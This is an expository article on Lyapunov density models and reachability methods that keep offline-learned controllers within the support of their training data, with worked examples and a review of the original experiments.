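# Lyapunov density models and reachability guarantees for staying within offline data support

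## Why a familiar next step is not enough

A controller learned from a fixed set of recordings, such as logs of a robot's movements, is dependable, at best, where the recordings are plentiful. It can take a step that looks entirely familiar and still arrive at a state from which no familiar action remains. Lyapunov density models and state-constrained offline reinforcement learning both address this problem by keeping the controller within the situations that its training data cover. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first method, which combines an estimate of how plentiful the data are with a tool from control theory. The second method lets a controller move only to recorded states that it can reach.

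### Learning from recordings

At each moment, a controlled system has a state s, which contains everything about the system that is relevant to what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The controller applies an action a, such as a braking force, and the dynamics f determine the next state, s' = f(s,a). Kang and colleagues assume that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, where reward is a numerical score given at each step.

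Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as examples where this is unsuitable, because people are part of the environment, nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and a half-trained policy could seriously harm patients. The alternative is to learn from an offline dataset, a fixed set of recorded transitions (s, a, s'), with no further interaction during training. Logs of normal operations can provide this dataset, but filling its gaps afterwards is often impractical. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, gives near-failure driving as an example of data that engineers cannot easily add.

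To do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently from it. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore describes the task as answering "what if" questions about courses of action missing from the data. Acting differently causes distribution shift, meaning that the states and actions the policy encounters in use follow a different distribution from those it learned on.

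The tutorial shows the damage in a case that ought to be easy. Suppose the dataset gives the correct action for every recorded state, and a policy trained to copy those actions errs with probability ε on states drawn from the same distribution. Over a task of H steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes is a constant plus H²ε. If the policy could instead collect correct actions for the states it visits, the bound would be a constant plus Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1. The extra factor of H appears because a single mistake can lead the policy into states unlike its training data, where the error rate ε no longer applies and the policy may keep erring until the end of the task.

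Errors can compound much more severely when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator of an expert has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data. This happens even though disturbances in those systems die away on their own. They also proved that plain copying works, with limited compounding of errors, if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's data are sufficiently spread out.

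### Why optimisation finds the errors

Training fits a model to the recorded transitions. It does not penalise wrong predictions away from those transitions, so the model's output there depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate.

These errors matter more than they would if a controller encountered them at random, because an optimiser favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 5. Nine are well recorded and correctly valued, but the model values the unrecorded tenth at 9. A planner that picks the highest value will pick the tenth every time. If the model had valued it at 1, the error would have done no harm, because the planner would have picked another action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how overestimates then spread in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action partly from the estimated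 value of the best action at the next state. An inflated value at one state enters the estimates for the states that lead to it, and then the estimates for earlier states.

When the learned component is a model of the dynamics, researchers call this problem "model exploitation". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower under the true dynamics. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable once the set of candidate policies is rich enough. It also computes how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in total variation (a standard distance between distributions), and reversals of up to one unit of reward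 are tolerated, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the model error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only to 101 steps.

The error in that calculation is the worst case over all state-action pairs, including those that nobody recorded, so an offline dataset cannot show that it is small. This suggests confining the controller to pairs where the model is supported by data.

Short plans offer some protection too. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, executes only the first, then plans again from the state it observes. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which applies MPC to a learned model, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging a two-link pendulum upright. The paper tentatively attributes this mainly to the short prediction horizon and partly to replanning. The result covers only one task,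 for which the model was accurate, and *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) still lists exploitation in poorly supported regions as a weakness of current methods that train policies inside learned models.

### The one-step density constraint

Keeping a controller within the data requires a measure of how familiar each state-action pair is. The data density P(s,a) measures how likely a pair is under the distribution that produced the dataset. A pair can have low density because the state is rare, or because the state is common but the action is rare there. For example, cars often travel at 100 km/h, but hardly ever with the steering wheel turned fully left.

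Given a threshold c > 0, a pair is in-distribution at level c if P(s,a) ≥ c, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The in-distribution pairs form the set

D_c = {(s,a) : P(s,a) ≥ c}.

For continuous states and actions, the size of the density P depends on the units of measurement, so the threshold c has no natural value and the user has to choose it. P is also unknown, so in practice a density model fitted to the dataset estimates it. Kang and colleagues concede that membership in D_c does not guarantee accurate predictions. They use it as a simple proxy for reliability, as many earlier methods do.

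The obvious way to use the proxy is a one-step density constraint, which rejects any action for which P(s,a) < c. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, calls this kind of rule "greedy" and compares it to a drone flying towards a tree. The drone flies straight on because there is no obstacle at the next timestep, and by the time the tree is one step away, it can no longer turn. It has already passed through a state that Kang calls "irrecoverable", meaning that the state was itself safe but every continuation from it led to a crash.

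Roboticists have studied the physical version of this problem for some time. *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle 2 metres from a large wall and travelling towards it at 100 km/h. He calculates that a unit mass braking with at most unit force needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v, so the region of inevitable collision in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed. The region can also extend well beyond the obstacle. If an aeroplane cannot avoid hitting something once it has entered a cave, the region includes the whole cave and every state outside it from which the plane cannot avoid entering.

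The same reasoning holds with missing data in place of the wall. Suppose a car obeys LaValle's formula, and its dataset densely covers all speeds up to 4 and every strength of braking, but only at distances of more than 5 from a wall, because a safety driver always took over at that point and the logging stopped. The car is now 12 from the wall and moving towards it at speed 4. The state and every available action are familiar, so the one-step constraint permits them all, including coasting. But the car needs a distance of 8 to stop, so even the hardest braking brings it to rest 4 from the wall, inside the strip without data. To stay within the data, it had to be braking its hardest before it came within 13 of the wall, and the density check gave no warning there either. The car can still stop before it hits the wall, but to do so it must rely on a model whose predictions this close to the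 wall have no data behind them.

Checking the density of every step in a plan can still miss a departure from the data just after the plan ends. Kang and colleagues note that methods combining MPC with learned models typically plan as few as 10 or 20 steps ahead, about 150 times fewer than the full task requires. Longer plans require more computation and accumulate more model error.

### Energy functions and invariant sets

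Control theorists avoid the long lookahead at each step by doing it once, beforehand, and storing the result in a function of the state. If that function accounts for irrecoverable states, a controller can choose each action greedily, provided that it checks this function rather than the original constraint.

Classical Lyapunov functions concern stability around an equilibrium, a state s_e at which some action a_e holds the system still, so f(s_e, a_e) = s_e. For a system without a controller, a Lyapunov function assigns each state an "energy" that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and never rises as the system evolves. For example, if s' = s/2, the function s² works. Starting from s = 2, it takes the values 4, 1, 1/4 and so on.

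A control Lyapunov function extends this to systems with a choice of action. In the form that Kang and colleagues use, it is a continuous function W that grows without bound as the state moves far away in any direction, and it satisfies three conditions:

1. for every s there is an action a such that W(f(s,a)) ≤ W(s);
2. W(s) > 0 for every s ≠ s_e;
3. W(s_e) = 0.

The first condition does the work. It does not say that the energy will stay down, only that some action can always keep it from rising. (Many textbooks require a strict decrease away from the equilibrium, which makes the state converge to it. The weaker condition is enough for staying nearby.)

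Consider the system s' = 2s + a, where s is a single number and the action a can be any number. With a = 0, a state of 3 goes to 6 and then 12, moving away from the equilibrium at zero. The action a = −1.5s gives s' = 0.5s, which cuts W(s) = s² to a quarter of its previous value, so W is a control Lyapunov function. The states with W(s) ≤ 9 are those from −3 to 3. From s = 3, the action is −4.5 and the next state is 1.5, so W falls from 9 to 2.25. Because this rule never increases W, a state that starts in the interval stays there forever under the rule.

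A set is control-invariant if, from any state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside forever. For any k ≥ 0, the states where W(s) ≤ k form a sublevel set of W, and this set is control-invariant. If W(s) ≤ k, then by the first condition some action a gives W(f(s,a)) ≤ W(s) ≤ k, and the same condition applies again at the next state. A condition on single steps therefore guarantees that the system can stay in the set over an infinite horizon.

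The result depends on which actions are available. Restrict the action in the same system to between −1 and 1. From s = 1, the action −1 still holds the state at 1. From s = 1.1, even repeating the action −1 takes the state to 1.2, then 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2. The interval from −3 to 3 is therefore no longer control-invariant, although a system that starts at 1.1 stays inside it for four more steps before leaving. The largest control-invariant set within it is the interval from −1 to 1, and s² no longer meets the first condition outside that set. A weak motor or a rule against actions missing from a dataset would impose such a limit.

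Neither density models nor Lyapunov methods can handle that rule alone. A density model describes where the data lie, but not where an action leads. Lyapunov methods account for the dynamics, but they usually require a known f, and they measure safety by closeness to a fixed point, which may be far from the data. In the system with unrestricted actions, bringing the state from 3 to 1.5 takes an action of −4.5. If the data contain no action that strong, the stabilising controller leaves the data on its first move.

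## What a Lyapunov density model guarantees when it is exact

Kang and colleagues combine the two approaches by changing the control Lyapunov function. Their function depends on both the state and the action, and it measures energy by −log P(s,a) (natural logarithm) instead of by closeness to an equilibrium. This quantity is low where the data are dense and high where they are sparse. For example, it is 0.69 at a density of 0.5 and 4.61 at a density of 0.01. The requirement P(s,a) ≥ c becomes −log P(s,a) ≤ −log c.

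### The definition and the proof

A Lyapunov density model (LDM) for the dynamics f and the data density P is a continuous function G(s,a) that satisfies two conditions at every pair (s,a):

1. the dynamics condition: there is a next action a' such that G(f(s,a), a') ≤ G(s,a);
2. the density condition: G(s,a) ≥ −log P(s,a).

The dynamics condition extends the control Lyapunov condition to state-action pairs. The density condition allows G to be low only where the data are dense.

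For a threshold c, let I_c be the sublevel set of pairs with G(s,a) ≤ −log c. The central theorem of Kang and colleagues is that every pair in I_c has density at least c, and that from any pair in I_c some sequence of later actions keeps the system in I_c forever. The proof extends the argument for control Lyapunov functions:

1. Take a pair (s₀,a₀) in I_c, so G(s₀,a₀) ≤ −log c.
2. By the density condition, −log P(s₀,a₀) ≤ G(s₀,a₀) ≤ −log c, so P(s₀,a₀) ≥ c.
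3. The system moves to s₁ = f(s₀,a₀). By the dynamics condition, some action a₁ gives G(s₁,a₁) ≤ G(s₀,a₀) ≤ −log c, so (s₁,a₁) is in I_c too.
4. Steps 2 and 3 now apply to (s₁,a₁), then to the pair after it, and so on without end.

The argument does not depend on a planning horizon or a reward, and it holds for every threshold c, so a user can compute G first and choose c afterwards.

The theorem establishes that a familiar future exists, but not that a given controller will follow it. For example, if only one of ten actions available at s₁ satisfies G(s₁,a) ≤ −log c, a controller that checked G only at s₀ could pick any of the other nine. To guarantee that it stays within familiar states and actions, the controller must execute only actions with G(s,a) ≤ −log c at every state it reaches. The dynamics condition ensures that such an action is always available, provided that at least one was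 available at the start. If the starting state has none, the theorem gives no guarantee at that threshold.

The simplest controller that obeys the rule always takes the action with the lowest G. It stays within the data but ignores the task. Control engineers usually prefer to let the task controller act freely and have a safety controller override it only when the system is about to leave the safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes this as a least-restrictive safety filter.

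Staying close to the training data is also different from staying safe. If a dataset contains thousands of recordings of cars standing still after a collision, those states have high density and an LDM will permit them. Kang and colleagues describe the two aims as orthogonal. Their guarantee concerns the reliability of the learned controller, so physical constraints need separate treatment.

### The LDM that permits the most

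The two conditions allow useless LDMs. Suppose that −log P never exceeds 5. The constant function G = 5 then satisfies both conditions, but for any threshold with −log c below 5, its set I_c is empty, so the controller has no permitted actions. Adding 1 to a good LDM also gives a valid LDM, but one that is stricter than necessary.

The maximal LDM avoids this waste. At every threshold, its set I_c is the largest control-invariant set of pairs inside D_c, the set of all pairs with density at least c. It has an explicit formula:

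G(s₀,a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t,a_t).

To compute the maximal LDM, we find the least familiar state-action pair along each possible future, then choose the future in which that pair is most familiar. "Maximal" refers to the model's sets, which are the largest of any LDM because its value at every pair is the lowest.

To see that the formula gives an LDM, separate the present pair from the rest of the future:

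G(s,a) = max{−log P(s,a), min over a' of G(f(s,a), a')}.

The left side is at least as large as either term on the right. One term gives the density condition and the other gives the dynamics condition. To see that no larger invariant set exists, take any control-invariant set inside D_c and any pair in it. Some future from that pair stays in the set, so −log P never exceeds −log c along it. The best future is at least as good, hence G ≤ −log c, and the pair was already in I_c. (The definition also asks for continuity, which Kang and colleagues assume for the formula and which the argument above does not use.)

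The separated equation also suggests how to compute G. Start with G₀ = −log P and apply the right-hand side repeatedly:

G_{k+1}(s,a) = max{−log P(s,a), min over a' of G_k(f(s,a), a')}.

This is the LDM backup without discounting; with a discount factor γ below 1, it converges to somewhat different values. After k rounds, G_k(s,a) is the lowest value achievable for the worst state-action pair among the present one and the next k. Adding a step can introduce a worse pair but cannot remove one, so the values never fall as k grows. They also cannot exceed G, because an infinite trajectory includes its own first k steps. They therefore converge to a limit.

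Kang and colleagues state that the limit is G wherever G is finite. This is true for discrete states and actions. At most 1/c pairs can have probability c or more, so the set of pairs with G_k ≤ −log c can shrink only finitely many times. Once it stops shrinking, every remaining pair has a successor in the set.

With continuous states, the claim needs a further condition that their theorem does not state. Suppose that one action can send a system to any position u above 0 and up to 1, that the position then doubles at every step, and that the data cover exactly that range. A small enough u keeps the system within the data for any finite number of steps, but no u keeps it there forever, because the only position that stays put is 0, which the data exclude. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, identified this kind of gap between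 "any finite number of steps" and "forever", and proved that it disappears if the sets involved are compact. For an LDM, it is enough that f is continuous and that D_c is closed and bounded. I_c is then what remains of D_c after the iteration has finished removing pairs.

### Left or right

An example with five recorded pairs shows how a Lyapunov density model differs from a density check. At the starting state s₀, the controller can go left or right. Going left leads to state L, whose only action leads to state E, where the system loops. Going right leads to state R, where the system also loops. The probabilities below sum to 1.

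| Pair | Leads to | P | −log P | Maximal LDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left at s₀ | L | 0.20 | 1.609 | 3.912 |
| the only action at L | E | 0.02 | 3.912 | 3.912 |
| loop at E | E | 0.53 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| right at s₀ | R | 0.10 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| loop at R | R | 0.15 | 1.897 | 1.897 |

With c = 0.05, −log c is 2.996. The one-step density constraint allows both directions, and a controller that favours familiar actions will go left, which is twice as common in the data as going right. From L it then has to take an action with density 0.02, which is below c.

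After one round of the backup, left has a value of 3.912, the larger of 1.609 and the 3.912 at L. Right has a value of 2.303, the larger of 2.303 and 1.897. A second round changes nothing. Since 3.912 is above the threshold of 2.996 and 2.303 is below it, the LDM constraint rejects left and permits right.

The left path ends in the best-covered loop, with density 0.53, but this doesn't improve its score because the LDM scores a path by its lowest density, however briefly the path stays there. This is strict but defensible, since the system may never reach E if the model is wrong about what happens at L. A user willing to pass through one low-density state can lower c to 0.02, which permits the left path.

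### Why looking further ahead does not repair the density check

A planner that checked two steps would also have detected the problem at L, but the data can run out just after a plan of any length ends. Kang and colleagues constructed a counterexample for every horizon H, and the case H = 3 can be followed by hand.

States and actions are whole numbers, the dynamics are s' = s + a, and the reward at each step equals a, so the controller wants to move right. It starts at 0. The data have the following distribution:

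- at states 0, 1 and 2, the action +1 has probability 1/8 each;
- at states 0, −1 and −2, the action −1 has probability 1/8 each;
- at state −3, the action 0 has probability 1/8;
- at state 3, each of the 100 actions 0, 1, …, 99 has probability 1/800.

Everything else has probability zero. In the paper's story for this pattern, a player walks left or right, finishes when they reach one end, and at the other end tries one random action before the recording stops.

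Suppose the planner knows the dynamics and P exactly, plans three steps ahead and uses a threshold of 1/8. From state 0, exactly two plans satisfy the constraint. Going right three times uses the pairs (0,+1), (1,+1) and (2,+1) and earns 3, while going left three times earns −3, so the planner goes right. At state 1 it plans again. The only recorded action at states 1 and 2 is +1, so it cannot turn round within the data, and the third step of any plan now falls at state 3. The planner arrives at state 3, where even the most common action is a hundred times too rare to meet the threshold.

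A planner with a horizon of four would have caught this, and would then fail on a dataset whose corridor is one state longer.

The maximal LDM for these data takes only two finite values. At state 3, the action 0 keeps the system in place at a density of 1/800, so G(3,0) = log 800 = 6.685. The other actions there lead to states without any data, which makes their G infinite. The backup then carries 6.685 down the corridor, reaching (2,+1) in the first round, (1,+1) in the second and (0,+1) in the third. On the left-hand side every pair keeps the value log 8 = 2.079, because the system can walk to −3 and stay there. At the threshold of 1/8, −log c is also 2.079. The LDM constraint therefore forbids the very first step to the right, and the controller goes left, loses 3 units of reward and never leaves the data. (The rule printed in the paper's proof has a sign slip. The actions that work are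 −1 until the system reaches −3, then 0.)

The hundred actions in state 3 have a total probability of 1/8, the same as state 1 or state 2. A density model of states alone would give state 3 the same density as those states, which is a good reason to define familiarity on state-action pairs.

The protection still depends on the threshold c. If the user sets c to 1/800 or lower, the LDM permits the walk to the right, because the user has accepted densities of 1/800.

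### How the recorded behaviour shapes the invariant set

How much of D_c remains depends on what the recorded actions could do. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional linear system whose state spirals outwards from the origin without control, but can be brought back by a suitable action. They computed the maximal LDM exactly by running the undiscounted backup on a grid of 201 × 201 × 101 points (two dimensions for the state and one for the action), which took about a minute on a laptop.

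In one dataset, the states cover a bounded region evenly and the actions are random and centred on zero, so weak actions are much more common than strong ones. At a high density level, only weak actions meet the threshold, and they can hold the system only very near the origin, so the invariant set is tiny. In the other dataset, the actions scatter around those of a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller that stabilises such systems. The common actions therefore bring the state back, and the invariant set contains most of the volume of the dense region.

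The one-dimensional system s' = 2s + a from the previous section shows the size of the effect. Suppose first that a noisy version of the stabilising rule a = −1.5s collected the data, with density

P(s,a) = (2/π) exp(−s² − 4(a + 1.5s)²).

If c is the peak density divided by e, about 0.234, then D_c contains the pairs with s² + 4(a + 1.5s)² ≤ 1, which include states from −1 to 1. The noise in the action is b = a + 1.5s. The next state is 0.5s + b, and its square is at most half of s² + 4b². If the controller then acts without noise, −log P at the next step exceeds its minimum by only that square, so it has not risen. In this case −log P satisfies both LDM conditions by itself, so all of D_c is invariant and the backup leaves −log P unchanged.

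If the random actions are centred on zero instead, P(s,a) = (2/π) exp(−s² − 4a²). At the same threshold, D_c again contains states from −1 to 1. But holding the state at s requires the action −s, which raises s² + 4a² to 5s², and waiting raises it further because the state grows. The state can therefore stay within D_c only if 5s² ≤ 1, which means s is between about −0.447 and 0.447. Both datasets cover the same range of states, but the zero-centred one supports staying in less than half of it.

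A third dataset in the paper forms a ring around the origin. The two-dimensional system's rotation carries the state round the ring, and the LDM identifies a region, I_c, where the state can circulate indefinitely. The policy that always minimises G stays within the data when it starts inside I_c. It leaves the data from another starting point that is in D_c but outside I_c, because no policy can stay within the data from there.

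### What separates an LDM from its relatives

A density model gives −log P, which always meets the density condition but may fail the dynamics condition. It meets both in the stabilised example above and in a system that never moves, where repeating an action repeats the same state-action pair. In other cases, the gap between G and −log P measures how far the log density must later fall below its current value.

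The ring shows how an LDM differs from a control Lyapunov function. The system stays near the data without settling anywhere, and the data need not contain an equilibrium. Kang and colleagues also prove that the older concept reappears as a special case. Suppose that action a_e holds the system at the equilibrium s_e, that G grows without bound far from the origin, and that G has its unique minimum at (s_e,a_e). Then

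W(s) = min over a of G(s,a) − G(s_e,a_e)

is a control Lyapunov function. It is zero at s_e and positive everywhere else because the minimum is unique. To check that it need not rise, take the action a* that minimises G at s. By the dynamics condition, some next action has a G no higher than G(s,a*), so W at the next state is no higher than W(s). For the stabilised data above, the formula gives W(s) = s², the same function that served as the energy in the previous section.

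The closest relative is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the states from which a system can avoid failure forever. It starts from a function h(s) that is negative in failure states. The value V(s) is the lowest h that the system meets under the best possible policy, and in discrete time, as *CrossSafe* (2026) sets out, it satisfies

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s,a))}.

If we apply this to state-action pairs instead of states and define failure as low density by setting h(s,a) = log P(s,a) − log c, the value is V(s,a) = −log c − G(s,a), which is non-negative exactly on I_c. The two recursions are identical apart from a change of sign and a constant. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) already described the iteration starting from h as the standard way to compute V.

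In 2022, Kang and colleagues applied this existing recursion to a data density. Engineers usually design h by hand from the limits of the physical system and assume that they know f, whereas here the constraint comes from the dataset, and the estimate of G can too. The density also gives every level of G a meaning. Sublevel sets of any reachability value are invariant, but most users care more about whether a car hits the wall than about whether it stays 1.3 metres away, while a user of an LDM may well want to compare several density thresholds.

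The shared recursion has many solutions, and the iteration finds the right one only from a suitable start. Akametalu and colleagues note that sufficiently low constants solve the reachability equation. With the sign reversed, these are the high constants that satisfied the LDM conditions but were useless. In the left-or-right example, starting from G = 5 everywhere leaves G unchanged, and the constraint at c = 0.05 then rejects all five pairs, including the harmless loop at R. Starting from −log P avoids this. Discounting also removes the false solutions, but El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) note in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that the 2018 discounted version only approximates the original reachability problem.

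Control barrier functions address the same safety problem with less computation, but often with a smaller safe set. Such a function B(s) is non-negative on a control-invariant set that contains no failure states, and a filter changes each action as little as needed to keep B from falling too fast. Engineers often write B by hand. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) shows that the resulting set always lies within the maximal invariant set that reachability computes, and is often strictly smaller. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that reachability values can serve as barrier functions. An LDM also provides a barrier function for any fixed c, namely −log c − min over a of G(s,a). This function is non-negative exactly where a permitted action exists, and wherever it is non-negative, some action keeps it from falling.

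Because G is defined on state-action pairs, a controller can judge an action by comparing G(s,a) with −log c. G already accounts for the dynamics, so the controller doesn't have to predict the next state first, as it would with a function of states only. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) uses a function Q(x,u) of state and action in the same way, under the name "model-free safety filter".

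### Rantzer's densities are something else

Control theory has had "density functions" since well before LDMs, and the resemblance in name is unfortunate. Rantzer (2001), in *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem*, considered a system in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x), with an equilibrium at the origin. He looked for a non-negative function ρ, defined away from the origin, such that ρ(x)f(x)/|x| has a finite integral over |x| ≥ 1 and

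∇·(fρ) > 0 at almost every x.

The symbol ∇· is the divergence, the net rate at which something flows out of a point. If such a ρ exists, trajectories from almost every starting point tend to the origin, meaning that the exceptions have zero total volume. In one of his examples, ρ(x) = |x|⁻⁴ proves this for a system in the plane that has a second equilibrium at (2,0). The only exceptions are the starting points on the horizontal axis at or to the right of that equilibrium.

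Rantzer interprets ρ as the steady density of a substance that appears everywhere in the state space and drifts along the trajectories, piling up at the origin. This ρ does not depend on a dataset, and it certifies where trajectories end up, whereas an LDM certifies that the system can remain where the data are. Karabacak, Wisniewski and Leth (2016), in *On the Almost Global Stability of Invariant Sets*, extended the theorem to discrete time and call ρ a "Lyapunov density". They also observe that ρ has infinite total mass whenever trajectories from outside the target set only approach it and never enter it. In that case ρ cannot be a probability distribution, so it cannot be the distribution that generated a dataset. The theory is still in use, for instance in *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity* (2026), so a search for "Lyapunov density"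 will find both this work and work on LDMs.

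## How the model is learned and used, and what the experiments showed

Computing the maximal LDM exactly requires knowing the dynamics f and the data density P. Both are unknown when only a dataset is available, so Kang and colleagues approximate the LDM with neural networks trained on the same dataset as the controller.

### Estimating the density

The first step is to fit a density model E(s,a) that approximates −log P(s,a). Kang and colleagues use a neural spline flow, a network that learns a reversible map from the data to a simple distribution such as a bell curve. The density at a point is the height of the bell curve where the point lands, times the factor by which the map stretches the space around that point. For example, if the map sends x to 4x, the density at x = 0 is 4 × 0.399 = 1.596, where 0.399 is the peak of the standard bell curve. Its negative logarithm is −0.467. Densities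 of continuous quantities can exceed 1, so E and G can be negative.

Other density estimators would also work. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises a policy for entering low-density regions and compares five kinds of estimator, including flows and diffusion models. It treats density as a proxy for how well the data cover a region, not as a direct measure of the dynamics model's accuracy there.

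The fitted flow then gives every recorded pair a value of E, which serves as its label when G is trained. In two of their three tasks, Kang and colleagues overwrote some of these labels by hand. Where a recording had ended early, for instance because the robot fell over, they assigned a density far below that of any pair in the dataset. In terms of −log P, the new label is the highest value in the dataset plus three standard deviations. (The printed formula subtracts three standard deviations from the minimum, which makes sense only if E stands for log P.)

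### Training G

Two networks learn together from the recorded transitions (s, a, s'). One outputs G(s,a), and the other is a policy π that looks for the action with the lowest G. Each training step makes two changes:

1. G(s,a) moves towards the target max{E(s,a), γ G(s', π(s'))}.
2. π(s) moves towards actions with a lower G.

The training target for G is the LDM backup. It uses the policy's action π(s') because an exact search over next actions is difficult when actions are continuous and have several dimensions. It also uses the recorded next state s' in place of f(s,a), so G can be trained without a model of the dynamics. Most of the code can come from soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has the same two-network structure and also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

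Step 2 is the weak point because a policy that searches for low values of G will find actions where G is low by mistake, just as a planner finds actions whose rewards are overestimated. In the left-or-right example, the LDM rejects going left because the only recorded action at state L has a value of 3.912. If the network wrongly gives a second, unrecorded action at L a value of 1, the policy picks that action, the target for going left becomes max{1.609, 1} = 1.609, and the LDM no longer rejects going left. Kang notes in her summary of the work that the LDM can itself suffer from the distribution shift it is supposed to prevent.

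The algorithm has two defences against this. The first is to train two versions of G and use the higher value in the target, so an action looks familiar only if both values are low. (Methods that maximise reward use the lower of two values for the same reason.) The values come from "target networks", delayed copies that move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks at each step, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly.

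The second defence is a penalty adapted from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method. It raises G on actions drawn from the policy and from the whole range of possible actions. Fitting G to its target counteracts this increase at recorded actions but not at unrecorded ones, so G stays higher there and marks them as less familiar.

The penalty as printed is −β log Σ exp G(s,a), where the sum runs over actions and β sets the strength. It mostly raises values that are already high. If two untried actions have values of 2 and 6, about 98% of the upward push goes to the one at 6, which the constraint would probably have rejected. Mirroring CQL would instead give β log Σ exp(−G(s,a)), which puts about 98% of the push on the action at 2. The code may well use this second version, since the appendix has at least one other sign problem.

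Values that are too high can also persist. The practical algorithm starts from an ordinary initialised network instead of −log P, and the penalty then pushes values up, so the undiscounted backup can again settle on false solutions. With γ = 0.9, a mistaken value of 5 at the loop at R falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and reaches the correct 1.897 in the tenth round. A value that is too high makes the controller too cautious, whereas the error at L let it leave the data.

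### Planning with the constraint

A separate network learns the dynamics from the same dataset. The MPC planner then searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, subject to G(s,a) ≤ −log c at every step of the plan. It draws random action sequences, discards those that violate the constraint, and executes the first action of the best remaining sequence. Kang and colleagues drew 8,000 candidates per decision for one task and 1,024 for the other two.

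If every candidate fails, the controller executes the action chosen by π, the policy trained to minimise G. All candidates can fail because the system is already outside the invariant set I_c, where no action can pass. The action with the lowest G then leads to the most familiar future still available. Alternatively, the random draws may have missed the permitted actions. If 1% of the sampled range passes, the chance that 1,024 independent draws all miss it is about 3 in 100,000, but if only 0.1% passes, the chance is 36%.

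A stricter threshold gives more protection from model errors but less freedom to pursue the task. To make settings comparable across methods, Kang and colleagues express the threshold as the percentage of the dataset it excludes, so 0 admits every recorded state-action pair and 100 admits practically none.

The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to reach a target position, illustrates the trade-off. At 0, the loosest setting, the planner exploits errors in the dynamics model and the robot falls over. At 50, it hops to the target. At 100, it stands still. The dataset includes experts coming to a stop, and a robot that is standing still can stay that way indefinitely, so standing still is a good way to stay within the data. Almost every candidate fails the constraint at this setting, so the fallback policy, which does not take the target into account, is presumably in control most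 of the time. Reward is therefore low at both 0 and 100, but the failure rate is high only at 0.

### Three simulated tasks

Kang and colleagues tested the method on the hopper, a lunar lander that must land on a given pad, and a simulated patient whose blood glucose the controller regulates with insulin.

| Task | State and action dimensions | Recorded transitions | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
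| Hopper | 12 and 3 | 8,499,511 | experts moving to random positions, with added noise |
| Lunar lander | 8 and 2 | 1,650,022 | experts landing in random places, with added noise |
| Blood glucose | 2 and 1 | 1,000,000 | a standard feedback controller aiming for a level of 140 |

In the first two tasks the target varies from test to test, so copying the recorded actions would not be enough. For example, a hopper that starts to the right of its target has to hop backwards. The noise in the hopper data varied between recordings, so the dataset contains both clean and very erratic movement.

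Kang and colleagues compared the LDM constraint with three baselines, all of which planned with a learned dynamics model. The first used the one-step density constraint. The second rejected an action if the predictions of five separately trained dynamics models differed too much. The third had no constraint. The first two also had their own fallback policies, each trained to satisfy the baseline's constraint as well as possible. Kang and colleagues ran each task with five random seeds and reported the median reward.

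The LDM constraint performed best on all three tasks. The density and ensemble constraints came next, and the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded at all. (The appendix also mentions a fourth task, a ventilator, but does not describe its data or setup.)

The main comparison uses each method's best threshold, chosen after seeing how every threshold performed. This treats the methods equally, but a hospital could not choose its threshold this way, since offline learning is supposed to avoid trying out thresholds on patients. Kang and colleagues therefore also added up each method's reward over a range of thresholds, which favors methods that still perform well when the threshold is poorly chosen.

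### How far the comparison tests the idea

An LDM is supposed to keep the system within the data, but the experiments did not measure this directly. Kang and colleagues saw no clear way to judge objectively whether a trajectory was in-distribution, so they counted failures instead, such as the hopper falling over or the patient's glucose becoming dangerously high or low. This is a reasonable substitute because most of the recorded data come from states where nothing has failed. It is also imperfect, because a hopper can move in a way that nobody recorded without falling, and it can fall from a position that is in the data. The results are therefore better evidence about whether the constraint is useful than about whether the guarantee held.

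The relabelling of early endings is a bigger problem, because it gave G explicit information about failures in the hopper and lunar lander tasks. The density constraint, as the appendix describes it, used the flow's own output, and the ensemble used only the disagreement between its models, so neither had this information. The LDM therefore had an advantage in the comparison of failure counts.

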